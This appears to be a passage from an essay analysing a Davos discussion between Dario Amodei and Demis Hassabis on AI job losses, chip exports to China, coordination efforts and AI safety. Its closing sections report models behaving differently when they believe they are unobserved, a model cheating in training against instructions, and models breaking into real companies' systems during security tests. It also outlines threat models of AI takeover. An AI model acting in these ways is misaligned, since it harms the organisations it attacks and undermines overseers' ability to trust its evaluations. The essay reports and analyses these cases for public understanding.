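The 11% fall in the payroll study works out at about 3% a year, a quarter of the slowest pace that fits Amodei's forecast. Even if we count every job lost since November 2022 towards his total, employment of young people in exposed occupations would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026 to reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030. The one-year version of the forecast has already failed, and the five-year version can still come true only if the decline speeds up sharply.

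Such an acceleration would be good evidence for Amodei's forecast about junior jobs. The evidence would be stronger if the losses spread to workers in their thirties, as he expects at Anthropic, and if companies that adopted AI heavily cut more junior jobs than similar companies that didn't. If the gap for young workers stopped widening through 2027 and 2028 while AI kept improving, that would count heavily against the forecast, since he argues that AI will improve faster than people can adapt. Low unemployment alone wouldn't refute it, but would refute his accompanying forecast of 10–20% unemployment.

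### Income and purpose after AGI

Minton Beddoes asked whether governments understood the scale of the problem. Hassabis said there was nowhere near enough work on it, and that he was constantly surprised, even at Davos, by how few professional economists were thinking about what happens after AGI. He said AI might produce enough wealth for a "post-scarcity world", but he didn't know whether the right institutions existed to share it fairly.

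Hassabis's complaint is too strong if it means economists are ignoring AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more than 20 recent studies of AI and employment, and the Stanford lab that published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* has a research area called "Economics of Transformative AI". But most of the employment studies measure what has happened since 2022. They can't show how a government should support people whose labour nobody needs, which is what Hassabis was asking about.

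Amodei has given more detail on distribution. He told Axios that the government might take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. The article suggests this could eventually raise trillions of dollars, but raising $1 trillion in a year would require about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly the annual output of the whole US economy. In his January essay, Amodei favours progressive taxation more generally, possibly aimed at AI companies, and suggests that companies might one day keep paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value.

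Hassabis worries more about "meaning and purpose", which he thinks may be a harder problem than income. Government payments can't give people the feeling that somebody needs what they do. He is still hopeful. People already pursue art and extreme sports without much thought of economic gain, and he expects more sophisticated versions of these, along with exploring the stars.

He may be underrating the problem of income. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have because they create economic value. If companies no longer need workers, strikes lose their force and governments no longer depend on taxing wages. People would then have to secure a share of the wealth after losing much of their power to demand one. Many retired people with enough money already live well without paid work, which suggests that purpose is the easier problem for anyone whose income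 is safe.

### The risk of a backlash

Minton Beddoes compared AI with the globalisation of the 1990s, when governments did too little for people who lost their jobs and a public backlash followed. Hassabis agreed that the same could happen with AI and called people's fears about their livelihoods reasonable. He thought the industry should do more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which brings "unequivocal goods". He also mentioned Isomorphic, the company DeepMind spun out to work on curing diseases. Hassabis said AI companies had to demonstrate such benefits, "not just talk about it".

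The comparison with globalisation suggests that this won't be enough. Globalisation brought benefits, including cheaper goods for almost everyone, but they did not satisfy the people who lost their jobs when factories closed. A new medicine is a bigger benefit than a cheap television, but people who lose their jobs would still need an income.

By the autumn of 2026, many Americans had worries about AI beyond jobs. In an AP-NORC poll published in October (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More projects like AlphaFold might persuade people that AI is useful, but they could still want its development to slow down.

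## Chip sales to China, a slower pace and keeping AI under control

Amodei and Hassabis also wanted AI development to go more slowly. Hassabis raised the idea, saying that a slightly slower pace than even he was predicting might help society "get this right", though it would take coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When Minton Beddoes suggested at the end that everybody should hope the two men took longer, Hassabis answered that he would prefer that and thought it "would be better for the world".

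The World Economic Forum and Digital Watch transcripts both attribute that last line to Hassabis. Reports that credit Amodei with it have the wrong speaker, though they are right about what he wanted.

### Amodei's argument for withholding chips

Amodei asked why, if AI could be ready in one to two years, the companies couldn't slow down to Hassabis's five to 10. "Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes. He said they couldn't, and gave an argument with four steps:

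1. Rival countries, above all China, are building the same technology at a similar pace, so anyone who slows down alone will lose the lead.
2. The US and China can't easily agree to slow down together, because it would be very hard to enforce the agreement.
3. China needs American chips to keep up, so the US should stop selling them.
4. That leaves a race between companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they can settle among themselves.

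*The Adolescence of Technology* makes the same case with a more modest aim. In it, Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and hopes only for "a slight moderation". He argues that withholding chips from China would give democracies a lead of a few years, part of which they could use to build AI more carefully.

The fourth step is weaker than he made it sound. He described the remaining race as one between "me and Demis", but OpenAI, Meta and others were also in it. He concedes in his essay that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. He therefore asks for a legal framework that covers all of them, which two friendly chief executives can't provide.

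### What the US was selling, and why

A week before the session, the US had made chip sales to China easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the US had tested the chips. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, sellers also had to identify people in certain countries who would use the chips over the internet.

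Asianet Newsable put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's newest chips, which President Trump had kept out of the deal. But the H200 was still about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip, according to *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025). Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027.

Minton Beddoes said the administration's reasoning was to bind China into US supply chains. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, more specifically wanted to take customers from Huawei by selling China good but lagging chips. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers by removing their American competitors and giving Chinese engineers a reason to fill the gap, whereas continued sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

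Amodei replies in a footnote to his essay that nobody can get China "addicted" to American chips because its government will build its own industry whatever the US does. Some evidence supports him. Within a week of Trump's announcement in December 2025, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). *Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Nvidia later obtained licences for limited quantities but expected no meaningful shipments soon, because both governments were restricting them.

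The number of chips sold matters more than the decision to sell any. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that, without sales limits, China would buy more than 2 million H200s in a year. That would cut the US advantage in installed AI computing power from over 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. Sales of a couple of hundred thousand would change much less, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese companies already smuggle in or rent abroad.

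### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Amodei said on stage that he might accept the administration's logic for telecoms equipment, but not for something as significant as AI. He compared chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and celebrating because Boeing had made the casings. He repeated the comparison that day in a separate interview, which Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

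Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy" when Patel put it to him later in 2026. He argued that China already had more computing power than whatever amount the critics feared, because it makes millions of chips itself and has enough spare electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He said the US could still lose the world's developers, who are used to building on American hardware. He repeated his complaint about the comparison in a talk at Stanford, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

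Huang has an interest in selling chips, and his argument doesn't explain why Chinese companies would ask for Nvidia's chips if Chinese ones were a full substitute. Phillips-Robins reports that Chinese companies call the chip shortage their main constraint, and cites estimates that US firms would produce at least 50 times as much chip performance as Chinese firms in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz also argues, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, that China's capacity to make even much worse chips is severely limited.

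Still, Huang is right that the analogy is poor. A nuclear weapon has one use, while most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. Patel's alternative, enriched uranium, is better because it is an ingredient with both peaceful and military uses. Countries sell each other uranium for power stations, subject to inspection, so the comparison by itself suggests selling chips only if the seller can check how the buyer uses them, rather than banning sales. Checking is hard in China, where Phillips-Robins expects the US to struggle even to stop chips from changing hands.

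### How much time chip controls could buy

Amodei's one to two years and Hassabis's five to 10 differ by three to nine years. The American lead is far shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Using its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In October it put their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

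These figures compare only released models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer, but nothing suggests that it is years.

We can estimate how much controls would have to slow China. Suppose that, at today's pace, the American companies are 24 months from powerful AI and China is 27 months away. If the Americans slow down and take 60 months, the near end of Hassabis's range, controls would have to hold China below 27/60, or 45%, of its present speed for China to stay behind. If the Americans are instead 12 months away and China 15, and the Americans slow down to take 120 months, the limit for China is 15/120, or 12.5%.

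Controls would also have to keep working for the whole five or 10 years, but Amodei writes in another footnote to his essay that withholding chips can gain no more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own. By his estimate, controls can't support the nine-year delay, and the three-year delay is about the longest they could support.

The record so far is also discouraging. The US had more than 10 times China's installed computing power in late 2025, but its lead in AI has been only months. One explanation is that Chinese companies got around the chip controls with stockpiles, smuggled chips and rented computers in countries such as Malaysia. Another is that following is easier than leading, because a follower can study and imitate what already works. If that is the main reason, a leader that slowed down would also slow its followers a little, by giving them less to copy.

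To try to close one of the leaks, a new US rule requires licences from 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centres. That would halve its speed, which is close to the 45% that the easier case requires. But this is one company's reported expectation, and releases are a crude measure of progress.

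Chip controls may do more to limit how much AI China can use than to delay when China gets it. Patel pointed out to Huang that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, and running a million takes many chips. But some attacks need far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks.

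### Attempts to coordinate

Hassabis emphasized international agreement more than chips. In the session he called for international minimum safety standards for deploying AI, which he called "vitally needed". He also told Bloomberg at Davos that he would back a pause if everyone joined, a promise that requires nothing of him until somebody tries to bring everyone together.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an AI watchdog, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes as modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator that polices Wall Street brokers under government oversight. AI companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before going on sale in the US. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide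 slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year.

He called the government's recent treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". In June an export-control order had frozen the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Amodei had himself proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models.

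Either body could help with the race between American companies, which Amodei had been confident of settling, though neither could do much about China. A US regulator can keep a Chinese model off the American market, but it can't stop a Chinese company from training one or people elsewhere from downloading it. Testing before release also delays only the release, since a company can keep building the next model while it waits.

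By early December the companies had agreed to something weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic and Google, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Auditors may catch dangerous practices, but these measures don't limit the speed of development.

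Neither company appears to have slowed down. Anthropic's progress probably sped up during 2026, according to METR, even while Amodei was calling for legal speed limits. Google had Gemini 3 at the time of the session, released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and was on to Gemini 4 by October. According to Patel, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about a month so that American companies could fix their software first. This had a clear benefit, but it delayed public access rather than research.

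Amodei could fairly answer that his condition was never met, because China could still get computing power by other routes. But the H200 sales he objected to had not brought China many chips either. Commercial competition at home seems to have been enough to keep the companies racing.

### Deceptive models and the five risks

Minton Beddoes's last topic was the fear of an "all-powerful malign AI". She said models had proved capable of deception over the past year, and asked whether this had changed the two men's minds. Amodei said he had always been concerned. He accepted that something could go badly wrong, especially if companies raced with no guardrails, but he rejected doomerism. He thought people could learn to control these systems if they worked together.

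In his essay, Amodei explains why he is not a doomer. The usual pessimistic argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power and eventually take it from us. Amodei thinks this argument is plausible but not a proof. It assumes that an AI pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text. This reassures him only partly, because a model might still develop a paranoid or violent personality, or decide that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

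The Fermi paradox doesn't settle whether AI will lead to catastrophe. Hassabis's reply to the audience question gives a reason to doubt that AI elsewhere has expanded through space, but an AI that destroyed its makers and stayed on their planet would leave the sky just as empty, as would a dictatorship that used AI to prevent any further change. Even if the hardest step in evolution is behind us, as Hassabis guessed, that doesn't show that we are safe from a later catastrophe, and he took no comfort from it.

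An AI escaping human control is one of the five risks in the essay. The others are that terrorists or other small groups use AI to cause mass destruction, that a government or company uses it to seize power, that it throws the economy into turmoil, and that very rapid progress has harmful effects nobody foresaw. Amodei fears biological weapons more than other means of mass destruction, because AI could give an angry loner the skills of a trained virologist. Chip controls mainly address the seizure of power, where China's government is his greatest concern. They help with the other risks only if democracies use the extra time the controls give them.

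Amodei's main answer on stage to loss of control was mechanistic interpretability, which means looking inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. Anthropic's researchers have identified tens of millions of "features", patterns of activity inside Claude that correspond to recognizable concepts. They can switch some of these on and watch Claude's behaviour change. They have also traced circuits, the chains of features that carry out a task such as finding a rhyme.

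Looking inside a model matters because it may behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse. Researchers used interpretability to find this problem, which an ordinary test would have missed, but that doesn't show they could find every problem in a much more capable model.

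Critics object that such experiments entrap the model by placing it in situations that invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In his best example, from Anthropic's real training environments, Claude was told not to cheat, cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

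Hassabis called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space" and the best minds collaborate on it. He added that we might not have those conditions, because separate projects would be racing each other. He had just described such a race between companies and between the US and China, so his remark is less optimistic than it first sounds.

Events later in 2026 showed how an AI race and unpredictable models can combine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.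 Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so they are not examples of the deception Minton Beddoes had asked about. They are closer to the worry in the essay about an AI that thinks it is playing a video game. They also complicate the lesson of the earlier experiments, in which a model behaved worse when it believed nobody was testing it, because here the models did harm while believing they were in a test. Careful people had set up that test wrongly.
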